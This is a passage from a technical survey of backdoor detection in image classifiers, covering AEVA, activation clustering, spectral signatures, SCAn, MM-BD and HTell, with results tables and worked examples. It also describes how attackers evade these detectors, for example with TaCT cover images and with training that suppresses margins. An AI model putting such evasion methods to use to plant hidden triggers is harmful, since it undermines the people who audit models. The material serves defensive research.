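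AEVA therefore takes the largest peak over many images. If each peak independently has a 47% chance of looking ordinary, the chance that six peaks all look ordinary is 0.47⁶, or about 1%. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the largest peak of a clean class also rises as the inspector examines more images.

For candidate class t, AEVA takes the 40 images of one other class, finds a perturbation towards t for each image, and keeps the highest peak, called the global adversarial peak. It repeats this for each remaining class and adds up the peaks to get the class statistic. An unusually large statistic suggests a backdoor. A one-to-one backdoor might raise only one of the nine terms on CIFAR-10, so AEVA should be less sensitive to it, though Guo and colleagues did not test this.

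AEVA flags a class when its anomaly index exceeds 4, a cutoff that Guo and colleagues chose using a separate set of clean and backdoored networks. Their published code, *Detecting Backdoors in Black-box Neural Networks via Adversarial Extreme Value Analysis* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2022), includes an example of a backdoored CIFAR-10 network. The target class has a statistic of 0.145 and the median is 0.067, which gives the target an index of 8.37. A non-target class with a statistic of 0.093 has an index of 2.74, so the usual cutoff of 2 would have wrongly flagged it.

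### AEVA's accuracy and its cost in queries

Guo and colleagues trained 240 backdoored and 240 clean networks for each of three datasets, using five network designs. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for 60 backdoored networks per attack. The last three columns also include clean networks and compare AEVA with Neural Cleanse and DL-TND, another detector that uses the weights.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | AEVA, targets found | AEVA, correct verdicts | Neural Cleanse, correct verdicts | DL-TND, correct verdicts |
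|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of 4 by 4 pixels | 52 of 60 | 91.5% | 95.0% | 99.2% |
| Blended square of 4 by 4 pixels | 56 of 60 | 94.4% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Clean-label attack | 56 of 60 | 94.4% | 94.2% | 98.3% |
| Barely visible trigger | 56 of 60 | 94.4% | 95.8% | 99.1% |

AEVA comes close to Neural Cleanse with far less access. It passed 95.4% of the clean CIFAR-10 networks, raising 11 false alarms in 240. If the values were normally distributed with a known spread, only about one ten-class network in 3,000 would exceed an index of 4. Much of the excess probably comes from estimating the spread from only ten values. AEVA raised fewer false alarms on datasets with more classes, six on CIFAR-100 and two on Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), even though more classes mean more chances for an outlier.

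AEVA needs a very large number of queries because it works from labels. Guo and colleagues give no total, but their settings imply a minimum. On CIFAR-10, AEVA searches for a perturbation from each of 40 images in each of nine classes towards each of ten candidates, or 3,600 searches. If each of the 200 samples in a gradient estimate is one query, one estimate per search takes 720,000 queries in total, and every further step adds the same number. At a thousand answers per second, one step of all the searches takes 12 minutes.

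On Tiny ImageNet, one step would take about 318 million queries, or almost four days at the same speed. Guo and colleagues found that images from only eight of the 200 classes were enough to detect most backdoors. Using only those images reduces a step to about 13 million queries, or three and a half hours. The method could still be impractical if the server charges for queries or limits them.

### Large patches, several patches and several targets

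A larger patch spreads the perturbation over more pixels and lowers its peak. On Tiny ImageNet, AEVA identified at least 71.7% of the backdoored networks when the trigger was smaller than 14 by 14 pixels, or about 5% of the image, but it failed on larger triggers. NeuronInspect detected 14-by-14 patches on GTSRB, whose images are smaller, so that the patch covers 19% of each one.

The perturbation is also divided when several trigger patches lead to the same class. AEVA identified 81.7% of the Tiny ImageNet networks when the triggers were two 4-by-4 squares at different positions, and 48.3% when there were three. Guo and colleagues then replaced the largest value in each perturbation with the sum of the five largest, which raised the rates to 93.3% and 88.3% without changing the results for clean networks. In a similar test on GTSRB, Huang and colleagues found that extra triggers sharply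 lowered Neural Cleanse's index, while NeuronInspect's stayed fairly high.

AEVA's outlier test, like Neural Cleanse's, is weaker when backdoors target several classes. On CIFAR-10, AEVA identified at least 78.3% of the networks with one or two target classes but became unreliable with three.

### A faint pattern over the whole picture

A faint overlay can be a reliable trigger without any pixel standing out. If a perturbation were spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, its peak would be 1/3,072 of the total, the lowest possible. The target class might then have an unusually small statistic, but AEVA flags unusually large ones. NeuronInspect's sparseness feature has a similar problem, but its persistence feature could still help because a fixed overlay involves the same pixels in every image.

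Huang and colleagues tried one such network, with a pattern blended over the whole image at 10%. NeuronInspect gave the target class an index of 2.24 and flagged it, while Neural Cleanse gave it only 1.44 and missed it. An index of 2.24 is weak evidence of a backdoor, because GTSRB has 43 classes. If their values were normally distributed, a clean network would have at least one class with an index that high on the low side about 42% of the time. NeuronInspect did pick the right class, which suggests that the maps contained some trace of the trigger. Neural Cleanse can sometimes detect whole-image patterns, since it caught much fainter chessboards in the CIFAR-10 test by Xiang and colleagues.

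Guo and colleagues did not test AEVA on full-image overlay attacks. They argue that such attacks are impractical, because a network whose output changes after a slight change to every pixel must be unstable. To support this, they trained CIFAR-10 networks with randomly chosen overlays at 10% and added weak random noise, of magnitude 0.025, to clean images. The noise alone changed the predicted label of 67.8% of the images, compared with 0.2% in normally trained networks. An inspector could easily run this test using only the network's predicted labels.

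The argument doesn't fully explain the result, because a network can be very sensitive to one pattern without being sensitive to noise in general. If the overlay changes a typical pixel value by 0.05, its length is 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.8. Random noise moves the image only about 0.025 in that direction, less than 1% of the overlay's length. The networks may instead have learned to respond to speckle of any kind, which a random overlay could encourage. A smoother overlay might then pass the noise test, and an attacker could also add noisy images with correct labels to the training set.

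*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest published test of AEVA on this problem. The test used LIRA, an attack that generates faint noise for each image. AEVA did better on LIRA than on WaNet's warps, where it was close to guessing, but worse than the paper's own method, also called DeBackdoor. That method repeatedly makes random changes to a candidate trigger, mostly keeping those that raise its success rate, and judges each class separately instead of looking for an outlier. It ranked every LIRA and WaNet network above every clean one, but its usual cutoff, a score of 95%, would have missed some of them, since the LIRA networks on CIFAR-10 averaged 75%. DeBackdoor needs class probabilities to measure small improvements, so it can't replace AEVA when the server returns only a label.

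## Outliers among the activations of training images

An inspector who has the training set can look for the poisoned images themselves rather than reconstruct the trigger. These images are hard to find from their pixels, because photographs of the same class differ from one another far more than a small patch changes any of them. But the inspector can also run every training image through the trained network and compare the activations of an inner layer. The network has learned to treat the trigger as strong evidence for the target class, so the trigger should change those activations much more than it changes the image.

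### Splitting each class in two

A backdoored network may classify both a clean 4 and a 7 with the attacker's patch as a 4, but for different reasons. The clean digit has the shape of a 4, while the other has the shape of a 7 and a patch. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for this difference in the last hidden layer. Their method, activation clustering, works as follows:

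1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training image through it, record the activations, and group them by the class that the network predicts.
3. Reduce each image's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions in which the data vary independently.
4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres so that the images lie as close as possible to the nearer one.
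5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is needed because k-means splits a clean class in two as well. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

- **Relative size.** A clean class tends to split into two clusters of similar size, so a small cluster is suspicious. This assumes that the attacker poisoned only a minority of the class.
- **Silhouette score.** For each image, let a be its average distance to the other images in its own cluster, and b its average distance to those in the other cluster. The score is the average of (b − a)/max(a, b). It is close to 1 for two tight, distant clusters and close to 0 for an arbitrary split.
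- **Retraining.** The inspector removes one cluster, trains a new network on the remaining images, and has it classify the removed ones. The new network should give clean images their own label. It has not learned the trigger, so it should give poisoned images the label of their source class. The score is the number of images that receive their own label divided by the number that receive the most common other label. A score below 1 indicates poisoning.

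Chen and colleagues compared the tests on ten classes, each in a clean and a poisoned version. Seven came from MNIST, two from LISA (a set of cropped traffic signs), and one from a collection of film reviews.

| Test | Poisoned versions | Clean versions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images in the smaller cluster | 9–29% | 30–47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09–0.33 | 0.07–0.11 |
| Retraining score | 0–0.13 | 3.54–315.5 |

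Only retraining leaves a wide gap between the two columns, and Chen and colleagues recommend it, although it is the slowest method. A silhouette cutoff of 0.12 would have flagged eight of the ten poisoned classes and no clean ones. The relative sizes in the two columns are close because one of the traffic-sign classes was 30% poisoned, and two of the clean MNIST classes happened to split 30 to 70.

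On MNIST, Chen and colleagues tested activation clustering on an all-to-all backdoor, which the method can handle because it analyzes each class separately. With 10% of each class poisoned, it sorted 99.97% of the images correctly into poisoned and clean. The same procedure on raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly. On the traffic signs and the film reviews, activation clustering sorted every example correctly.

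K-means might separate natural subgroups of a class instead of the poisoned images. To test this, Chen and colleagues merged the sevens, eights and nines into one class and poisoned it with fours, fives and sixes. The method still sorted 99.9% of the images correctly. They suggest that the network never had to learn the difference between sevens and eights in the merged class, so the activations of these digits differed less than those of the poisoned digits.

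Once the inspector knows which images are poisoned and which class they came from, repairing the network is fairly quick. Chen and colleagues corrected the labels of the poisoned MNIST digits and trained the network further on those digits alone. The further training took 14 passes, compared with 80 for training from scratch, and reduced the error on a mixture of clean and poisoned digits from about a third to less than 2% for every class.

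### Averaging the images in a cluster

Chen and colleagues also averaged the images in each cluster so a person could check the result by eye. For the MNIST class 0, one average showed a 0 and the other a 9, the source class of the poisoned images. For the speed-limit signs, one average showed a speed limit and the other a stop sign. They also arranged small copies of a cluster's images in a mosaic, which clearly showed stop signs with a Post-it note.

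When only a few images in a class are poisoned, the clean images dilute the trigger in the class average. Clustering removes this dilution by separating the two groups. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, a white patch on 50 images was hard to see in an average that included 5,000 clean photographs. If clustering isolated those 50 images, their average pixel value would be 1 inside the patch and about 0.5 elsewhere. The standard error outside the patch would be 0.25/√50, or about 0.035, so the difference of 0.5 would be about 14 standard errors, and the patch would appear as a sharp white square on a grey blur.

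Chen and colleagues did not try this on CIFAR-10. A mosaic would probably be more useful there, because anyone can see that a picture labelled "cat" shows a car. In a clean-label attack, however, every picture matches its label, so the inspector would have to notice the trigger.

### Removing the images with the highest scores

Instead of splitting each class into clusters, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give every image an outlier score. They tested their method on CIFAR-10. It works as follows:

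1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. For each class, compute the average activations and subtract them from each image's activations r.
3. Find the direction v in which the centred activations vary most. This is the top singular vector of the table that has one row per image.
4. Give each image the score ((r − average)·v)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores from every class. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images that the inspector considers possible.
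6. Train a new network on the remaining images.

Tran and colleagues also tried this on the pixels themselves, but the trigger's signal was too weak.

Each attack used one source class and a small trigger (a single pixel, an X or an L). The attacker added 250 or 500 marked images to a target class of 5,000, or about 0.5% or 1% of the whole training set. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives the share of marked images that a network trained on clean data misclassifies as the target class.

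| Attack | Poisoned images added | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes to birds | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Planes to birds | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cars to cats | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cars to cats | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Ships to frogs | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
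| Horses to deer | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The full results cover 36 networks of this design. In all of them, retraining brought the attack success rate to within 1.5 percentage points of the clean network's rate. The filter missed the most poisoned images where the network had learned the trigger poorly. In the 25 networks with an initial attack success rate of at least 95%, it missed at most four. Even 57 remaining poisoned images were too few to plant the backdoor again.

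The method also worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one pet class, which increases the natural variation within the class. It removed all the poisoned car images from that class.

The filter discards many clean images. If the inspector allows for 500 poisoned images, the filter removes 750 from each of the ten classes, or about 15% of the training set, and at least 7,000 of those 7,500 images are clean. Accuracy hardly changed, staying between 92% and 93%. But the method removes the same number of images whether or not there is a backdoor, so the inspector can use it to clean a training set but not to find out whether anyone tampered with it.

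The strength of the top direction, measured as the ratio of the largest singular value to the second largest, might serve as a class statistic. Adding the marked planes to the clean birds raised this ratio from 1.07 to 1.34. For the cats, it rose from 1.14 to 1.83. Two classes are too few to show whether this ratio would identify the target class among ten.

### How far apart the two groups must be

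Let ε be the poisoned share of a class, Δ the difference between the average activations of its poisoned and clean images, and σ² the largest variance that either group has in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups almost completely if

|Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

The proof uses the formula for the variance of a mixture. Along any unit vector u, the variance of the whole class is the average variance within the two groups plus ε(1 − ε)(Δ·u)². If the gap between the groups is large enough, this last term makes the variance greatest roughly along the gap. The top singular vector then points roughly in that direction, and the poisoned images lie far out on one side.

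Suppose a layer has only two neurons and a class has eight clean images. Neuron A has an activation of 3, 1, −1 or −3, and neuron B has 0.5 or −0.5, with one image for each combination. The attacker adds two images in which A is 0 and B is 10, so ε is 0.2. Over all ten images, the variance of A is 4. The variance of B is 16.2, of which 0.2 comes from the scatter within the clean and poisoned groups and 0.16 × 10² = 16 comes from the gap between their averages. The top direction is therefore B. The average of B is 2, so the poisoned images score (10 − 2)² = 64, while no clean image scores more than 6.25.

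Now suppose that B is only 4 in the poisoned images. On a plot of the ten points, those two would still be far from the rest. But the variance of B is now 0.2 + 0.16 × 4² = 2.76, less than the variance of A. The top direction becomes A, where the poisoned images lie at the average and score 0. The filter would remove clean images and keep both poisoned ones.

K-means can fail in the same way. It minimises the total squared distance between the points and their cluster centres. Separating the two poisoned images gives a total of 42, but splitting the class between positive and negative values of A gives about 36.7, whichever side the two poisoned images are on. Independent component analysis would help, because it normally rescales every direction to equal variance before the clustering. Separating the poisoned images then gives the smaller total, 10.7 instead of 11.8. This may be one reason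 why Chen and colleagues got better results with independent component analysis than with principal components, which usually keep their original scale.

The gap the formula requires grows as the poisoned share shrinks, from 8.1σ with 500 poisoned images among 5,500 to almost 25σ with 50 among 5,050.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the CIFAR-10 networks seem not to have met it. For two of them, Tran and colleagues report how far the marked images shifted the class average. If each class contained 500 marked images, those shifts imply a gap of about 4.0σ for the birds and 5.6σ for the cats, taking σ from the clean images. The filter still removed nearly all the marked images, because the gap added more variance than the clean images had in any direction. This looser condition requires a gap larger than σ/√(ε(1 − ε)), which is about 3.5σ for 500 marked images and 10σ for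 50. A backdoor that the filter removes easily with 500 marked images could therefore survive with 50, if the network still learns it.

### Cover images

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple way for an attacker who controls only the training data to evade activation clustering, though Chen and colleagues had seen no obvious one. Tang and colleagues first measured how much an ordinary backdoor depends on the trigger alone. They put a square on 200 GTSRB traffic signs of a single class, about 0.5% of the training set, and gave them the target label. The trained network then assigned to the target class 54.6% of signs with the square, across all true classes, and 98.7% of random images that belonged to no class but had the square added. The square evidently dominates the activations, which makes the poisoned images easy to separate from clean images of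 the target class.

Tang and colleagues' attack, TaCT, reduces this dominance by adding images of other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, which is also how an attacker limits collateral damage. They call these cover images. With 2% attack images and 1% cover images in the GTSRB training set, the trigger worked on 98.0% of the source class and only 4.7% of the other images. The activations of a poisoned image then depend on its content as well as on the trigger. When they plotted the activations along the two directions with the most variance, the poisoned images were mixed with the clean ones.

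Poisoned and clean images can be separable even when a plot shows them mixed. In the example with two neurons and a gap of 4, a plot of neuron A alone would also show the poisoned images in the middle of the clean ones, because the trigger's effect is in neuron B, where clean images hardly vary.

### Measuring the gap against ordinary variation

An inspector could find such a gap by knowing which directions normally vary and which do not. SCAn, the detector that Tang and colleagues propose, learns this from all the classes together. It treats the activations of an image as the sum of two parts:

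r = μ + e,

where μ is the centre of the image's class and e is variation from sources such as lighting or pose. SCAn assumes that e follows the same normal distribution in every class. A face can smile or turn away whoever it belongs to, for example. If an attacker has added images from another class, the target class should have two centres instead of one. SCAn tests this in five steps:

1. Record the activations of the training images and of a small clean set.
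2. Use the clean set to estimate S, the covariance matrix of the variation e.
3. Split each class of the training set into two groups, assuming that they have different centres μ₁ and μ₂ but the same covariance S. Start from a random split, and alternate between estimating the centres and reassigning the images until the groups stop changing.
4. Compute how much better two centres fit the class than one.
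5. Compare the result across classes.

The fourth step is a likelihood-ratio test. Its statistic is

J = Σ [(r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μⱼ)],

where the sum runs over the images in the class and μⱼ is the centre of the image's own group. Each product is a squared distance in units of ordinary variation, so that a shift of 1 counts for more in a direction where clean images barely differ. If each centre is the plain average of its images, J equals nε(1 − ε)ΔᵀS⁻¹Δ for a class of n images.

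In the example, the clean images have a variance of 5 in neuron A and 0.25 in neuron B. The gap of 4 in neuron B is therefore eight standard deviations, and J for the poisoned pair, which scored 0 under spectral signatures, is 10 × 0.16 × 8² = 102. No split of the eight clean images alone gives a J above 8.

J is above zero even for a clean class, because the algorithm looks for a split that fits well. SCAn therefore compares J across classes. It rescales J, computes an anomaly index with the MAD, and flags a class if the index exceeds e² (about 7.4), a much stricter cutoff than the usual 2.

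### SCAn's results

Tang and colleagues compared SCAn with activation clustering and Neural Cleanse on 1,376 GTSRB networks and 320 CIFAR-10 networks for each kind of attack. On CIFAR-10, TaCT used 1,000 attack images and 1,500 cover images from three classes. The table shows the share of clean classes each method flags when its cutoff is set to catch 95% of target classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, all-to-one | CIFAR-10, TaCT | GTSRB, all-to-one | GTSRB, TaCT |
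|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.15% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 21.1% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Neural Cleanse | 5.4% | 92.5% | 9.4% | 95.3% |

Activation clustering is as good as SCAn on ordinary backdoors, including those on CIFAR-10, which Chen and colleagues had not tried, but cover images make it almost useless. If it flags 21.1% of clean CIFAR-10 classes and its errors are independent, about 88% of networks will have at least one false flag among their nine clean classes. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because Tang and colleagues appear to have judged the clusters by silhouette score instead of retraining, the test that Chen and colleagues recommend. But retraining can't help much if k-means has failed to isolate the poisoned images.

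Tang and colleagues dismiss spectral signatures as a special case of activation clustering and report no figures for it. The two methods do share a weakness, as the example shows. The attacks that Tran and colleagues tested also had a single source class, but they used no cover images, so the trigger could still dominate the activations.

Unlike the two older methods, SCAn needs some images that are known to be clean. It had 1,000 in the comparison. In another test on TaCT, 0.3% of the dataset was enough, which for GTSRB is about 118 images, or fewer than three per class. SCAn still worked when 17% of the images in each class of the clean set were poisoned.

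SCAn could also miss an attack that poisons very few images, because J is roughly proportional to the number of poisoned images when they are a small minority. Tang and colleagues also adapted SCAn to check incoming images one at a time, and estimate that this version needs about 50 triggered images before it can reliably recognise more. SCAn is also weaker when backdoors target many classes. With clean data amounting to 1% of the GTSRB training set, it began to miss targets when there were eight or more. With 18%, it could handle 21 targets among the 43 classes, close to the limit of any test based on the median.

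An attacker who knows about SCAn could look for a trigger that keeps J low. Tang and colleagues tried this by repeatedly changing the trigger, retraining the network and running SCAn. After 10,000 rounds, which took a month on two graphics processors, the target's index had not fallen. This is encouraging, but they tested only one search method, and the attacker could change only the trigger.

The assumption that every class varies in the same way suits faces and traffic signs better than CIFAR-10, where a bird can change its pose in ways that a truck can't. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that SCAn still works when this assumption is violated to some degree. In a set of face photographs, the classes for people who appeared both as babies and as adults had a higher index than other clean classes, but a far lower one than the target classes.

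### When poisoned and clean activations overlap

All three methods assume that the poisoned images of a class have a different average activation from the clean ones. This can be true even when the trigger is hard to see. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) describes the WaNet warp as well hidden in the picture but not in the activations, so these methods might find a warp even though it cancels out in an averaged image. *SoK* describes another attack, Adap-Blend, as hidden in the activations but not in the picture, and a third, Grond, as hidden in both.

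The assumption that the activations separate is weaker for triggers that the network has barely learned. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that they do not separate well for the single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues removed nearly all the images with small triggers, but missed the most where the attack worked least reliably. The two findings are compatible if separation depends on how strongly the network responds to the trigger and not on the number of pixels.

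Hidden-trigger attacks target the activations directly. The poisoned images look like ordinary members of the target class, but the attacker has adjusted them so that their activations resemble those of source images with the trigger. *PiDAn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that the activations of such images overlap with those of clean ones in a traffic-sign network. For three pairs of poisoned and clean groups, even a linear classifier trained on images labeled as poisoned or clean sorted only 68% to 77% of them correctly. An inspector without those labels could hardly expect a linear boundary to do better.

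Two groups that overlap in this way can still differ. For example, if two sets of points form the two strokes of an X, they have the same centre, so comparing their averages reveals no difference, but each set lies along its own line. SCAn would have trouble with such groups because it assumes that they have the same spread and differ only in their centres. PiDAn looks for the separate lines. It gives every image a weight and adjusts the weights until the weighted activations line up as closely as possible, which tends to give poisoned and clean images different weights. Wang and colleagues report that PiDAn detected more than 90% of the target classes and identified 95% of the poisoned images in tests on GTSRB and ImageNet.

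Activations may also fail to separate when nobody planted the trigger. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes patterns that act as triggers in networks trained on clean data. Adding images with such patterns to a class did not produce distinctive silhouette scores, and many clean sets scored higher than the mixed ones. This is expected if the patterns work through features that the network uses for ordinary images, since the network was never trained to treat the patterns as a separate cue.

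Abad and colleagues retested spectral signatures on CIFAR-100 with the method's default settings and averaged the results over several attacks and four network designs. The table's second column contains values calculated for attacks that relabel images, based on the 500 training images in each CIFAR-100 class.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned share of the target class | Attack success after filtering | Accuracy on clean images |
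|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 69.1% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 41.4% | 53.6% |
| 1% | 50% | 63.5% | 57.9% |
| 5% | 83% | 79.6% | 55.0% |
| 20% | 95% | 95.3% | 46.5% |

These results are far worse than those on CIFAR-10, but most of the tests fall outside the conditions for which Tran and colleagues designed the method. Their proof requires that less than half of the class is poisoned. At the two highest rates the clean images are the minority, so the filter may well remove them and keep the poisoned ones, which might also explain part of the loss in accuracy. The result at 0.5% is harder to explain because only a third of the class is poisoned, although the default settings may have removed too few images. Some runs failed or timed out, so the averages in different rows may not cover exactly the same networks.

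The inspector also needs a training set that contains the poisoned images. Abbasi and colleagues point out that an attacker who edits the weights of a finished network may leave no trace in the training data, in which case there are no poisoned activations to find.

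## Detectors that need no images

An inspector who has neither the training set nor any clean images can still test the network itself, which researchers call "data-free" detection. For each class, MM-BD searches for the image that the network assigns to that class by the largest margin. HTell feeds random numbers into the network's last layers, and the final-layer tests examine only the weights. However, HTell and the newer of the weight tests also need a collection of other networks that the inspector knows to be clean or backdoored.

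### The largest margin of each class

Borji pushed random images towards each digit, averaged the results and looked for a trigger. MM-BD (2022), by Wang and colleagues, runs a similar search but discards the pictures and keeps one number per class. That number is the largest margin the class can reach. The margin of class c for an image x is the lead of its logit over the highest of the other logits:

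margin = z_c(x) − max z_k(x), where k runs over all classes except c.

The procedure is as follows:

1. Start from an image whose pixels have random values between 0 and 1.
2. Change the pixels in the direction that raises the margin of class c, clip them to the permitted range, and repeat until the margin stops growing.
3. Do this from 30 random starts and keep the largest margin.
4. Repeat for every class, and compute the largest value's p-value from a curve fitted to the others, as described earlier.

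The search may end at any image with permitted pixel values, so MM-BD makes no assumption about how the attacker adds the trigger.

Wang and colleagues argue that the target class should have the largest value because the network overfits to the trigger. Ordinary features vary from picture to picture, while the trigger is nearly the same in every poisoned image, so the network learns to respond to it much more strongly. They illustrate this with artificial data consisting of three classes of 500 points each in a plane. After they added 10 or 100 poisoned points, the target class reached a much larger margin than the others, and the difference was clearer with 100.

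They also give an argument for linear classifiers. Suppose the classifier gets every training image right with a margin of at least τ. Let x be a clean image of the source class s, and let x + v be a poisoned copy with the target label t. Then

w_s·x − w_t·x ≥ τ and w_t·(x + v) − w_s·(x + v) ≥ τ.

Adding the two inequalities removes x and leaves

w_t·v − w_s·v ≥ 2τ.

The trigger has to cancel the evidence for the source class and then supply a full margin for the target. It therefore contributes at least 2τ to the target's lead over the source, where τ is the margin that training guarantees for an ordinary image.

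This does not prove that the target has the largest margin of any class, because the argument compares two lower bounds, and the best possible image for a clean class may have a margin far above τ. The argument also doesn't show how far the target leads the other eight classes, unless they are source classes too.

In real networks, a backdoor also seems to lower the scores of the other classes. Wang and colleagues searched a backdoored CIFAR-10 network, whose target class was "deer", for the image with the highest deer logit, without trying to lower the other logits. Those logits still came out much lower than in a clean network. The margin reflects this drop, which the deer logit alone would not show.

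Maximising the margin also avoids false alarms caused by similar classes. In a clean Tiny ImageNet network, the image with the highest logit for "plunger" also had a high logit for "drumstick", which left "plunger" with a small margin. If many classes have a similar class that shrinks their margin like this, a class without one looks like an outlier. Searching for the largest margin directly gives most classes a fairly large value, so such a class no longer stands out.

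### MM-BD's original results on CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues trained 30 CIFAR-10 networks for each of ten attacks. Each attack combined one of five triggers with either one source class or nine. The table shows the number of networks, out of 30, in which each method detected the backdoor and identified its target.

| Trigger | MM-BD, one source | MM-BD, nine sources | Neural Cleanse, one source | Neural Cleanse, nine sources | PT-RED, one source | PT-RED, nine sources |
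|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard | 26 | 27 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| One brighter pixel | 25 | 30 | 17 | 11 | 28 | 30 |
| Patch of random noise | 27 | 30 | 28 | 29 | 7 | 4 |
| Patch of one colour | 23 | 30 | 27 | 23 | 5 | 7 |
| Blended patch | 26 | 30 | 11 | 10 | 14 | 19 |

MM-BD is the only one of the three that works on every kind of trigger. PT-RED fails on patches and Neural Cleanse fails on faint local changes, as their assumptions would suggest. MM-BD found 147 of the 150 backdoors with nine source classes but only 127 of those with one source class. This fits the linear argument, since a one-source trigger has to overcome only one class. MM-BD took 27 seconds per network, while the other two took more than 300.

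MM-BD wrongly flagged four of the 30 clean CIFAR-10 networks, compared with seven for PT-RED and 13 for Neural Cleanse. Its nominal false-alarm rate is 5%, and a true rate of 5% would produce four or more false alarms about 6% of the time. The excess could therefore be chance, but it may well be real, because the fit used only nine values. Lowering the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.005 removed these false alarms but reduced the detection rate from 91.3% to 82.3%. On CIFAR-100, which supplies 99 values for the fit, all 30 clean networks passed. On GTSRB, which has 43 classes, MM-BD flagged three of 30 clean networks. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the unequal number of training images per sign, because a clean class with far more images than the others can also reach an unusually large margin.

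Detection depends on how well the network has learned the trigger. In a clean-label attack, MM-BD found one of ten backdoors when the trigger worked 11% of the time, and all ten when it worked 94% of the time. It also detected all ten backdoors that used WaNet warps and eight of ten that used input-specific triggers. In an all-to-all backdoor, every class is a target, so there are no clean classes for the fit. The margins of the target classes were still almost perfectly separable from those in clean networks, but an inspector needs clean networks to set the threshold.

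An attacker who controls training can keep the target class's margin down. Wang and colleagues did this by penalising the target's largest margin during training and rewarding large margins in the other nine classes. MM-BD gave the resulting network a p-value of 0.34 and did not flag it, although the trigger still worked 96% of the time. Accuracy on clean images was 88.8%, compared with about 91% for the other backdoored networks. One pass through the training data took 642 minutes, while 60 passes of normal training took 35. Rewarding large margins can also make MM-BD flag a class that is not a backdoor target. When Wang and colleagues did this for one class of a clean network, the network's p-value dropped to about 10^−11.

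These results were strong for 2022, but the method detected far fewer of the backdoors in later tests on more varied networks. Yang and colleagues have since extended it to suppress each class's intrinsic features.

### Random numbers in the head

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents HTell, a method that skips the search. HTell treats the network as two parts. The backbone turns an image into a list of activations, 512 numbers in the common design ResNet-18. The head, which is the last layer or layers, turns those numbers into class scores. HTell feeds random lists of numbers, called probes, straight into the head and checks whether one class receives an abnormal share of the response.

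The reasoning is easiest to follow for a head with a single linear layer, where the logit of class i is w_i·h + b_i. Here h is the list of activations, w_i the class's weights and b_i a constant called the bias. Suppose the trigger changes the activations of a clean image from h to h + δ. The target class t then beats class j by at least Δ if

(w_t − w_j)·h + (w_t − w_j)·δ + (b_t − b_j) ≥ Δ.

If the image belongs to class j, the first term normally counts against the target, so the other two must outweigh it. Training can achieve this by lengthening w_t, adjusting only the weights that δ affects, or raising the bias. Yu and colleagues argue that any of these changes enlarges or distorts the region of activations that the head assigns to the target. Random probes should then land in that region more often, or activate the target more strongly when they do.

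The distribution of the probes affects how strongly they respond to each change. If every entry is uniform between 0 and 1, its average is 0.5, so the average logit of a class is half the sum of its weights plus its bias. Suppose a head has 512 inputs and ten classes, and the target's weights are on average 0.01 higher than those of the other classes, a difference too small to notice in any single weight. The target's average logit is then higher by 0.5 × 512 × 0.01 = 2.56. With logits at these averages, the target receives about 59% of the probability and each other class less than 5%.

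If a probe's entries come from a normal distribution centred on zero, positive and negative entries cancel on average, so a class's average logit equals its bias, regardless of its average weight. A class with a long weight vector can still stand out, because its logit varies more from probe to probe and sometimes exceeds the others by a wide margin.

### Choosing the probes and the threshold

To choose between the two distributions, HTell sends 32 images of random pixels through the backbone and records the range of the activations. In designs such as ResNet-18 and VGG-16, the last step before the head is a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so HTell uses uniform probes. In designs such as EfficientNet and PreActResNet-18, activations can have either sign, so HTell uses normal probes. Their standard deviation is at least a third of the largest absolute value recorded, so that the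 probes cover the whole range. SqueezeNet's activations are never negative, but HTell uses normal probes for it because its head works differently.

The choice matters a great deal, as this comparison shows.

| Network design | Uniform probes, backdoors found | Uniform probes, false alarms | Normal probes, backdoors found | Normal probes, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.1% | 1.1% | 81.3% | 8.2% |
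| VGG-16 | 98.7% | 0% | 75.0% | 12.5% |
| EfficientNet | 62.5% | 10.0% | 96.8% | 0% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 57.1% | 9.1% | 98.1% | 1.1% |

HTell converts the logits for each probe into probabilities and computes one of two class statistics. If p_n is the probability that a class receives from probe n, and there are N probes, these are

mean = (1/N) × Σ p_n and norm = √(Σ p_n²).

The norm is more sensitive than the mean to a class that responds strongly to a few probes. Suppose two classes both have a mean of 0.1 over 100 probes. The norm is 1 for a class that receives 0.1 every time, but about 3.2 for a class that receives 1 from ten probes and 0 from the rest. Yu and colleagues use the norm for PreActResNet-18 and the mean for most other designs.

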